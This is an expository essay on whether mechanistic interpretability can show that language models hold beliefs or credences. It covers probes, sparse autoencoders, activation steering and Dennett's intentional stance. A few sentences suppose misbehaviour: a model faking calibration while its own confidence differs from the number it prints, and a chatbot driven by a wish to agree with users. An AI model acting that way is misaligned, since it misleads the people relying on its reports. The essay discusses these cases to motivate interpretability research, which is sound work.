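# Belief and Representation in Language Models: What Mechanistic Evidence Can Establish

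## What is being asked when a model is said to believe something

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and the result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. People who use, study or develop these systems routinely describe them in mental terms, saying for example that a model knows some chemistry or thinks that a question is a trick. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduces one of its studies by saying that such models "talk in words but think in numbers".

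A statement that assigns a mental or representational state to a system is an attribution. For people and animals, the evidence for attributions has mostly been behaviour. With a language model, developers can also inspect every number inside it, change any of them and run the system again. Mechanistic interpretability uses this access to explain what a neural network does by its internal states and operations. This makes practical the old philosophical question of whether evidence about a system's inner workings could make an attribution correct, or whether attributions are only ever more or less useful for predicting what the system will do. Opinion about language models is sharply divided. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls those who accept at least some mental attributions to the models inflationists, and those who reject them deflationists.

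Someone may object to the claim "the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" because they think that nobody means it literally, that models have no beliefs, or that models might have beliefs but nobody can tell. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, separate these objections into a semantic, a metaphysical and an epistemic question. Their subject is credence, or degree of belief (being 95% sure, say), but the questions also apply to belief.

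### What speakers mean, and whether the state exists

Keeling and Street argue that scientists mean it literally when they write that a model is 75% confident of something. The scientists offer measurements in support, which would be odd if they thought there was nothing to measure. But the phrase might only be shorthand for a claim about which word the network makes probable. Keeling and Street reply that scientists attribute confidence about all sorts of subjects, not just about which word comes next. This does not quite rule out the shorthand reading, since shorthand for a claim about word probabilities need not mention words.

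Scientists seem to want more from a language model than well-calibrated numbers (80% of the statements rated at 80% turn out true). They say they want honest models, and they worry that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model's own confidence can differ from the number it prints.

This shows that many scientists mean it literally when they say a model believes something. They could still be wrong, as chemists were about phlogiston. Other speakers can mean something else. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a fictionalist option, which treats talk of a model's beliefs as a useful pretence that doesn't commit the speaker to their existence.

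Whether models have credences depends on what counts as a credence. On a view common in economics, a credence is a formal construct. If someone's choices are consistent enough, a theorist can represent them as maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, whatever goes on inside them. Keeling and Street think that scientists mean something stronger when they attribute credences to models. They take scientists to mean a real state that helps cause behaviour and is of the same kind as in humans, though built from different material.

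The most promising argument Keeling and Street consider for such states is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate a simulated environment by text commands and afterwards describe its layout, and the model's having inner degrees of confidence about the layout would explain this ability. The reasoning resembles a well-known argument for scientific realism, the view that successful theories are approximately true and that the things they posit exist. According to that argument, the success of physics would be a miracle if electrons were not real. Keeling and Street think the inference is too hasty for language models, because learned statistical patterns in text might explain the same abilities. Even an inner signal that tracked the truth of statements would not settle whether the model believed them, since a system whose desires happened to line up with the truth would have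 the same signal. In 2024 they judged the evidence inconclusive. Later experiments have improved it, but understanding them requires some knowledge of how language models work.

### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, so the vector at "in" can include information from "Eiffel". Each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. The network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. If "Paris" has the highest probability, the program will probably print "Paris", append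 it to the text and run the network again.

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Weights are the billions of values that determine what each layer does. Training repeatedly adjusts them to make the actual next token more probable, and afterward they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the vectors that the network computes anew for each prompt as it produces an output.

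The conversion from logits to probabilities matters for the measurement of confidence. If $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose that "Yes" has logit 2, "No" has logit 0, and nothing else is in the running. At $T = 1$ the probability of "Yes" is 88%. At $T = 0.5$ it is 98%, and at $T = 2$ it is 73%, though nothing in the network has changed.

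### Could the usual measurements detect it?

Keeling and Street illustrate the common ways of measuring a model's confidence with the film *Fight Club*, which David Fincher directed. A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film, and accept the reply "75%". She can also ask a hundred times who directed it and count the answers. If 95 answers name Fincher, that suggests a confidence of about 95%, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino suggests about 40%. Or she can ask whether it is true or false that Fincher directed the film, and read off the probability of the token "True".

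With each method, it is unclear whether the number measures the supposed degree of confidence. A stated percentage is only one of several the model could have produced. How often an answer appears across repeated samples depends on the temperature and other sampling settings. Keeling and Street allow that the settings closest to training might remove this distortion, but nobody has explained why confidence should then show up in the frequencies. Token probabilities are assigned to strings, whereas a credence is confidence in a proposition. One might add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", since they all affirm the same thing, but there is no obvious rule for combining 70% on "Yes" and 12% on "probably" into a single degree of confidence.

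If these methods all measured one underlying state, their results should agree. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested this in five small Qwen2.5 models. It elicited confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a verbal label, and through a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for errors. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 set in advance. About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, yet in more than a quarter of those cases the model passed when it had the option.

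The mismatch between stated and internal confidence is not limited to small models. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports weak item-by-item agreement between the two across 30 models and 10 tasks. The mismatch may lessen with capability, though. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that stated probabilities measure belief relatively well, especially in highly capable models, when tested against the model's later decisions.

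### Reading an activation and changing it

Interpretability researchers try to get behind the output. Many of them work on the hypothesis that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations, so that a concept is present to the extent that the activation vector points that way. A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

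Here $h$ is the activation vector, and the researcher fits the numbers in $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as vectors recorded while the network processes sentences known to be true or false. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose that $h$ has only three, that "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" produces $h = (1, 3, -1)$, and that the fitted probe has $w = (2, 0, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The score is $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 + (-1) \times (-1) - 1 = 2$, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88, so the probe classes the sentence as true.

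That shows only that the information is there for the probe. To find out whether the network uses it, the researcher makes an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations, and watches what happens downstream. Subtracting $0.8w$ from the vector gives

$$h' = (1, 3, -1) - 0.8 \times (2, 0, -1) = (-0.6,\ 3,\ -0.2)$$

The probe's score drops to −2, and the probability it assigns to the statement being true drops to 0.12, because the researcher chose the edit to have that effect. The edit's effect on the model's answer depends on the later layers. Suppose the model must now answer "true" or "false", and the later layers compute the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false" as $u \cdot h$. If $u = (1, 0, -1)$, the difference falls from 2 to −0.4, and the probability of "true" falls from 88% to 40%. If $u = (0, 1, 0)$, the difference is 3 both before and after the edit. In this second case,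 the probe can accurately read truth from the vector even though the network does not use that information.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, intervened in this way on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The model answered multiple-choice questions with an extra option to abstain. They built a "confidence" vector $v$ by taking the model's average activation over 25 questions on which it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, and subtracting its average activation over 25 on which the preference was weak. They then replaced the activation $r$ with $r + \alpha v$ on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

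This evidence is stronger than what Keeling and Street had, because changing an internal quantity directly shifts a decision the way the quantity's label predicts. It is harder to say how well the label fits. Kumaran and colleagues chose the questions by the gap between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the vector may partly encode a leaning towards abstention rather than an estimate of being right. Their results for GPT-4o ease this worry somewhat, since the model's confidence, recorded before it had the option to abstain, predicted later abstention far better than the difficulty of the question did.

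Probe results also need to be checked against simpler explanations. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. On factual questions, the probes seemed to succeed in very early layers. But in 9 of 11 combinations of model and question set, a classifier given only weighted word counts from the question did at least as well as these early-layer probes. The early signal may therefore reflect the question's wording rather than anything the network had computed.

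### Features, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that sorts activations into candidate concepts without labels. It rebuilds each activation vector $x$ as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction, or feature, and the non-negative coefficient $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is. Training penalises both the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ and the total size of the coefficients, so nearly all the coefficients are zero for any given token. The dictionary can hold far more directions than the vector has entries because, according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many features along directions that are almost at right angles.

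In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions and images of the Golden Gate Bridge. The method made it possible for the first time to inspect a large model in this much detail, but the team reported gaps. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

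A feature with a convincing label need not be a part that the network works with. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and insist on keeping apart whether a feature's description is accurate, whether the feature is useful for some task, and whether the original model computes with it. For interventions they recommend the edit

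$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

where $D$ contains the dictionary's directions and $z$ and $z'$ are the old and new coefficients. It changes the chosen features and leaves alone whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Even so clean an edit can mislead. It may push on a part of the network that lies dormant in normal operation and change the answer by a route that the model never takes on its own. There is also some instability in the dictionaries themselves: according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), training the same autoencoder twice on the same data can yield different concepts.

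Features are parts of circuits, and a circuit is the portion of a network that causes some behaviour. For example, the attention operations and features that lead from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris" form a circuit.

### From an active concept to a belief

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction inside the network and for the thing in the world that the direction is about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend separating the two with the philosophers' terms "vehicle" and "content". The vehicle is the internal item, such as a pattern of activations. The content is what that item represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Probes and autoencoders locate candidate vehicles, but locating a vehicle does not settle what it represents or what makes it represent that. Calling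 a direction "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" assumes that it represents the bridge.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, and propositions from attitudes toward them. A proposition, such as *the Eiffel Tower is in Paris*, is true or false, while a concept, such as *Paris*, is neither. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument.

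Chalmers points out that if a monitoring tool shows the concepts *kill* and *humans* both active in a model, the model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Knowing the right proposition would not be enough either, because a system that represents the occurrence of a war may have it as a goal or may only register that it has happened. Anyone responsible for the system needs to know which. Similarly, if features for the Eiffel Tower and Paris are both active, the model could be representing that the tower is in Paris, that it is not, or that it is there in a story the user has asked for.

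Chalmers would like to close this gap with what he calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes in sentences. Current sparse autoencoders come closer to recording concepts. He also thinks researchers can define generalised attitudes that do not require a mind. In this thin sense, a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has 70 as its goal. This lets engineers avoid a debate about machine minds, but it changes the question, because a thermostat's "belief" is less than most people mean when they say that Claude believes something.

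### Stored and active states

Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional, and they call a judgement someone is currently making occurrent. Chalmers places a network's dispositional attitudes in its weights and its occurrent ones in its activations. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) makes the same distinction. When a model writes a detailed biography of Michael Jordan from a short prompt, the details must come from the weights because they are not in the prompt. The weights hold the link between Jordan and basketball even while the model is processing something else. Research on belief in language models has so far dealt mostly with the occurrent kind because probes read activations.

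In 2022 work that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues corrupted a model's activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until it stopped continuing with "Paris". They then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from those just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers could then retrain that layer to produce "Rome", and the edited model went on to advise flying to Rome to see the tower. But when prompted with "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who had come to believe that the tower was in Rome could do both. The edit therefore changed more than how the model completed one sentence, but it did not produce a belief of the kind people ordinarily have.

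Stored states are also hard to pin to one place. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that a model can reach the same fact by several separate computational paths, so blocking one path does not show that the fact is gone. A fact's absence from the model's answers does not show this either. In the experiments in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), new facts were written into a model one after another. Some early facts, written in by repeated statements, dropped out of the model's answers altogether, but sentences stating them kept about 69% of the increase in log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives a sentence) that the original training had produced. This measurement cannot settle whether the model still believes those facts, because that depends on whether belief requires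 being able to act on what one has stored.

### Correct, or merely useful

Suppose one person says that a model believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and another says it believes *people write* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The two attributions yield the same predictions in most conversations. If an unusual prompt makes their predictions differ, the one that better predicts the model's answer is more useful. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* defends belief on this ground, as a useful abstraction for predicting what highly capable models will do. Comparing attributions this way doesn't require looking inside the network.

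It is hardest to say what a model believes when two different attributions predict the same output for every prompt. If attributions are merely useful, there is no further question about which one is right. If one is correct and the other mistaken, some fact other than predictive success must make it so, and the natural place to look for that fact is the model's mechanism. The later layers might use a direction in the model's activations that tracks where things are, or one that tracks what people commonly assert, with the same answer to every prompt in either case. Intervening on one direction at a time could distinguish these two cases.

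Someone who thinks that belief attributions are merely useful can answer that a network's response to an intervention is more behaviour, and that the attribution that predicts it is again the more useful one. Whether this answer accounts for the realist's extra fact or concedes that it exists depends on what a belief is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes beliefs to be patterns revealed by the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Representationalists take beliefs to be inner states with the right content and causal role, so two systems with identical outputs could have different beliefs.

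## Dennett's answer: beliefs are patterns that prediction reveals

Dennett holds that success in predicting behaviour makes an attribution of belief correct, so he rejects the choice between correct and merely useful attributions. People can be wrong about whether an attribution predicts successfully. His view is a form of interpretationism, which holds that a system has a belief if attributing it is part of the interpretation that best predicts and makes sense of the system's behaviour.

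### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and use the laws of physics to trace the electrical activity through the machine. This always works in principle, but nobody could carry it out for a computer. She could instead take the design stance, studying the program and assuming that the machine will run as designed. People take the same stance when they rely on an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

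If the program is too complicated for that, she can work out the best move, given the aims and rules of chess and the information the machine has, and expect the machine to play it. This is the intentional stance. It is riskier than the design stance because she has to assume that the machine is well designed as well as working, but it may be her only way to predict the moves of a strong program.

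Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), reprinted in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), explains how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. We first work out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We then predict that it will pursue what it wants in light of what it believes.

As a rule of thumb, the predictor assumes that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A man in a crowded room probably has no belief about the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers, because it doesn't matter to him, although he could easily find out. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Someone who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see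 a snake. The predictor also starts by assuming that the system is rational, and revises that assumption downward when the system falls short.

The predictions are coarse. They may narrow a long list of legal chess moves to half a dozen likely ones, or show that a politician will side with the unions but not what words he will use.

### Objective, but visible only from the stance

Dennett requires the stance to add predictive power, which rules out trivial cases such as the lectern in a lecture room. We could describe the lectern as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and its behaviour would fit exactly. But we already knew that it would stay put, and chose the beliefs and desires to match. With people, the stance yields predictions that no other practical method can.

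But "practical" seems to make belief depend on the limits of whoever is predicting. Dennett discusses an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. To them we would be as simple as thermostats are to us, which raises the question of whether we would be believers only from our own point of view.

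Dennett finds that result intolerable because he thinks the Martians would be missing a real regularity. Suppose they predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. They still miss the regularity unless they see that a different person making different movements could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. In another example, a woman on the telephone learns that her caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, so the human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

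Dennett holds that belief is perfectly objective, although only someone who adopts the intentional stance can see it. Whether the stance would work doesn't depend on anyone choosing to adopt it. Readers sometimes overlook this claim of objectivity. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary written for people who work on AI safety, concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. Dennett uses the Martians to argue nearly the opposite, that the pattern is there even for observers who don't need it.

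In the essay, Dennett also explains what makes a belief attribution correct. To believe that *p* is to be a system whose best interpretation, meaning the most predictive one, includes the belief that *p*.

### When a pattern is real

A sceptic may still ask what it means for a pattern to be there when nobody is looking. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answers with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white to make five black bars, and added a different amount of random noise to each picture. The bars are obvious in the picture with the least noise and impossible to see in the one with the most.

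Sending a picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. A description such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 …" is usually shorter. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself. Dennett uses this idea to test whether a pattern is real. A pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

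Information theory shows how much noise the bars can survive. Suppose each dot independently has a probability $q$ of being the wrong colour. The most efficient code that makes use of the bars then needs, on average, about

$$L(q) = c + 900\left[-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

bits, where $c$ is the small fixed cost of describing the bars. At 1% noise the second term is 73 bits. At 25% it is 730, which still saves something. At 50% it is the full 900, and mentioning the bars only wastes $c$ bits. This is the condition of Dennett's noisiest picture, and he accepts the consequence that the bars are not really in it, even though the program that made it started from bars.

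Dennett says a description has to belong to a general system, so we can't shorten it by naming the pictures A to F and sending a single letter. A system with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the dot-by-dot list.

Belief attributions compress behaviour in this sense. It is easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick comes at him, and hopeless to calculate it from the photons that reach his eye and the chemistry of his nerves. But a story about what the lectern wants is also shorter than a record of the position of every atom in it, so being shorter than the full record is not enough to justify attributing beliefs. To exclude the lectern, we must add that "it stays put" predicts its behaviour just as well and more simply. McAllister describes a similar difficulty in the philosophy of science, where data contain many patterns and someone has to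 explain which of them are evidence of anything in the world.

### A world with nothing hidden

Dennett uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to extend his argument from dots to minds. The game takes place on a grid of cells, each on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. That rule is the whole physics of the Life world, and nothing in that world is hidden, so anyone who applies the rule can predict the future perfectly.

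People who watch the game soon stop talking about cells and start talking about gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally across the grid, and eaters, which can destroy a glider in four ticks. The cells stay in place while the glider pattern moves across them. Predictions about gliders are quick to make but slightly unreliable, since stray debris can break a glider.

Gliders and eaters can serve as the parts of a general-purpose computer. By one estimate, a self-reproducing configuration containing such a computer would take about $10^{13}$ cells. If the computer were running a chess program, an observer who realised this could predict what the configuration would do by looking for a good chess move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

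Developers have much the same access to a language model, since they can read every weight and activation. Dennett's example shows that someone could have complete access to a system in this sense and still not know that it was playing chess.

### Two observers who both get rich

Suppose two people, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder for each prediction. Brown says his pattern is the real one. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his method is easier and he can place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that choosing between them is an ordinary trade-off between accuracy and effort.

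Brown's pattern in this example could simply be a refinement of Jones's. Dennett's more radical case concerns a woman called Ella. Jones and Brown each attribute a full set of beliefs and desires to her. The two sets agree in outline but not in every detail, and each man dismisses his failed predictions as noise. Suppose they each make 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. They agree and are right on 850, and they agree and are wrong on 50. They disagree on the other 100, and each is right on 50 of those, so both men are right 90% of the time. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use the other's successes to improve his own account.

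Brown and Jones may disagree about something momentous. Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett denies that this shows Brown had the truth about her mind, since Jones has had comparable successes elsewhere. He agrees that a close look at Ella in her last moments would have favoured Brown, but says that anyone who looks that closely has dropped to the design or physical stance. Both men chose to ignore such detail to make prediction feasible.

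Dennett thinks some accounts of a person's beliefs are better than others. If Jones can save his account only by supposing that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, that counts against it. But he thinks two accounts could pass every such test and still disagree about important cases, and there would be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs.

Donald Davidson, a philosopher who also tied belief to interpretation, thought such rivalry was harmless. He compared two interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which record the same facts in different ways. Dennett calls the analogy flawed because Jones and Brown can make substantially different predictions about what Ella will do.

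The same could happen with a chatbot. One researcher might treat it as holding firm opinions that it sometimes states carelessly, and another as having few opinions and a strong wish to agree with the user. If both predicted its behavior equally well over thousands of conversations, and neither could learn from the other, Dennett would say that the chatbot has no hidden real opinion.

Dennett acknowledges that his argument depends on what produces the order in behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are sentence-like structures in the brain, which behaviour reflects with some noise. If Fodor is right about a system, there is a further fact about which Jones and Brown can be right or wrong. Stable ties of the kind Dennett describes are possible only if something other than such structures produces the order. Whether this is so is an empirical question for each kind of system,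 and researchers can investigate it in language models.

### The program that wanted its queen out

Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement of this goal. Dennett concludes that the remark describes a feature that emerges from all the program's operations together.

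In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) describes several ways a chess program could end up bringing its queen out early. The programmer might try to keep the queen at home by having the program consider its least valuable pieces first, but also have it score moves by how aggressive they are. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects most of them and reaches the queen too soon. Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre, and good opponents might exploit them until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins thinks it misleading to say in this last case that the program thinks anything about its queen, since early deployment is the opponent's goal.

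Dennett is almost as reluctant to attribute the belief to a program that does contain the instruction to bring the queen out early. He argues that following a rule is different from believing it, because the program cannot use the instruction as a premise in reasoning or weigh evidence against it. A rubber band, for example, follows the rule "if pulled, stretch" without believing anything.

Dennett's standard can accommodate some of this. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics would keep its queen back, while the one that overrates aggression would still bring it out. The attribution therefore predicts the second program better across a wide range of games, and knowing the mechanism helps a tester choose which games to try. But if two programs would play alike against every opponent, Cummins could still attribute the belief to only one of them, and nothing in Dennett's standard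 would justify the difference.

Dennett does not count every apt description of behaviour as a description of belief, though. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (1995), he quotes with approval roboticist Maja Mataric's remark about her robots: "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing."

### What evidence from inside can explain

If the intentional stance works on a system, there must be some reason why. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett compares talk of messages and commands inside a brain to a loan. A theorist who calls something a signal has assumed that some other part is clever enough to read it, and has to repay the loan by finding a mechanism that does the job without such cleverness. That requires evidence about the system's internals. Successful predictions can't replace this evidence, because they rest only on the assumption that the system is well designed and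 so can't confirm any particular account of the design. By this reasoning, a researcher who predicts a chatbot's answers by attributing beliefs to it has not yet learned anything about its activations.

Dennett gives inner representations a similar place in *True Believers*. We attribute beliefs to a system because the intentional stance predicts its behaviour, and only then try to interpret some of its inner states as representations. A state counts as a representation because of its part in regulating the behaviour of such a system. On this account, an interpretability researcher who finds a direction that separates true sentences from false ones has a candidate explanation of belief, provided that the model's behaviour already warrants talk of belief.

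The standard does constrain what a believer can be like inside, because anything that behaves as flexibly as a person must have very complex internal machinery. A simple thermostat would work equally well connected to a water tank, so there is little reason to say its states are about heat. Dennett imagines giving it eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the ability to shop for fuel. Each addition requires more complicated machinery and makes it harder to move the device to another job without the device detecting the change.

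Whether that interior contains one state for each belief is a further question. Dennett separates two claims. The first, which he considers established beyond doubt, is that behaviour has the pattern we describe in terms of belief. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain produces that behaviour. In 1981 he expected some loose version of the second claim to prove correct, mainly because nobody could think of another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possibilities. But he thought it might be false, and that people would still have beliefs if it were.

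*Real Patterns* contains a visual argument for this. Dennett printed a second set of striped pictures by a different process. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced positions, then repeatedly chose a small group of neighbouring dots and gave them all the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly crisp edges, although the program never contained a perfect set of bars. A careful observer can tell the two processes apart, because the second more often puts an edge one dot out of place. Dennett argues that it can still be reasonable to describe both sets as five bars.

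Dennett suspects that human belief resembles the second set. Brain processes are messy and have many dimensions, and they look like a collection of definite beliefs partly because people have to express them in separate words. A language model has learned from those words and answers in them, so it could give the same impression of definiteness.

### Two black boxes

Dennett (2010), in *Two Black Boxes*, retells a fable he first published in 1995. A wire connects two boxes. Pressing button *a* on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing button *b* makes a green light flash. Scientists tap the wire and find that each press sends a different sequence of 10,000 bits. If they alter a sequence on its way, an amber light nearly always comes on.

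They open the boxes and find two ordinary computers running enormous programs. They can trace any sequence through the second computer, step by step, and see why it lights a particular lamp. But they cannot predict the colour for a new sequence without running it, or say what all the red sequences have in common.

Then the two programmers explain. Each had spent years filling a database with facts about the world. Button *a* makes the first computer choose a statement that is true according to its database, translate it into English and send it. Button *b* does the same with a false one. The second computer translates the sentence into its own code and checks it against its own database. Red means true, green means false, and amber means that the sequence isn't a proper English sentence. Anyone can now produce a red sequence by encoding "Houses are bigger than peanuts."

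Strictly, red means true according to the second database, and some of its entries are mistaken. Dennett grants that an extremely complicated description in terms of bits alone would also pick out the red sequences, but nobody could use it to explain the regularity or compose new examples.

The fable gives good reason to doubt that a complete record of a network's computations will show what the network believes. It gives less reason to think that looking inside is pointless. The programmers mostly told the scientists what the boxes contained, which was a database of statements and a procedure for checking sentences against it. The scientists could have discovered this themselves if they had thought to look for English sentences. They had all the low-level facts but had not found the right level at which to describe them. The boxes are also an easy case because they store their "beliefs"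 as separate entries, unlike the chess program that tended to bring its queen out early.

### The charge of instrumentalism

Instrumentalists think that a theory is only a tool for prediction, and that its success gives no reason to believe that the things it mentions exist. Dennett's early writing can be read as instrumentalist. In 1971 he said that calling something an intentional system means only that attributing beliefs to it helps to explain and predict it, not that it really has beliefs. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a later passage in which Dennett sketches what he saw as an emerging consensus that there are strictly speaking no such things as beliefs, though talk of them is "practically indispensable".

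Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find one by cutting an object open. His example of an equally precise but useless point is the centre of the smallest sphere that encloses every sock he has ever lost. He thinks centres of gravity, by contrast, deserve to be called real because they help to represent real forces.

He also contrasts the stance with astrology, which also offers an elaborate system of patterns. People have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has by betting on them. If belief talk were merely a popular way of speaking, it would have followers, as astrology does, but it wouldn't reliably predict what people do.

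Another form of the charge is that patterns cause nothing and the physical details do all the causing. Dennett answers with the example of a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour or typeface. Researchers can test this as they would any other cause, by varying one thing at a time, and the regularity they find links the size of the crowd to what people come to believe.

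These replies rebut the simple charge that Dennett is an instrumentalist. He thinks that an interpretation is correct if it predicts a system far better than any other, and that anyone who rejects it is mistaken. When two interpretations predict equally well, he lets observers choose whichever is more convenient, which is much closer to instrumentalism. Asked whether he is a realist or an instrumentalist, he says that his view is clearer than either label. His realist critics think belief requires more than a real pattern in behaviour. They imagine machines that produce all the right behaviour from a stored list of answers, and deny that such machines believe anything.

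### The stance applied to language models

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) treats the intentional stance as a harmless shorthand. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, which is harmless because nobody takes the remark seriously enough to reason with the phone. He argues that language models are so convincing that people may well take such remarks about them seriously, so researchers should use words like "believes" with care.

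Shanahan imagines a simple chatbot that correctly says that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A user may casually say that the chatbot knew this. But the network at its core only models which words are likely to follow which, and Shanahan denies that such a network could have beliefs at all. He thinks the complete chatbot is at least the right sort of thing to have beliefs, but that it still falls short because it cannot check its statements against the world and revise them accordingly. He finds talk of belief more compelling for a system that consults outside sources and updates itself. Chatbots that search the web at least partly fit that description.

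Shanahan uses the intentional stance differently from Dennett. For Dennett, if attributing beliefs to the chatbot is by far the best way to predict it, then the chatbot has them, and there is no stricter sense in which it could "really" have them. Shanahan doesn't appeal to a hidden metaphysical fact either, but when he asks whether a system really believes something, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about how the system works. For him, mechanistic evidence can therefore affect whether we should use the word "belief", while Dennett uses such evidence mainly to explain why attributing beliefs helps us predict the system.

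Dennett asks whether we can predict a system's behaviour by taking the intentional stance, and a thermostat can be predictable in this way without resembling a person. He also expected psychology to go on to find the mechanisms. Some enthusiasts for the stance hold a more extreme view. They say that because a language model's answers are often hard to tell from a person's, we should evaluate the model by its behaviour, and that there is nothing else to evaluate.

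Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, stays closer to Dennett. Frankish distinguishes deep theories, which take beliefs to be inner states that cause behaviour, from shallow theories, which take them to be dispositions of the whole system. He adopts a shallow theory, partly to give language models the best chance of qualifying as having beliefs.

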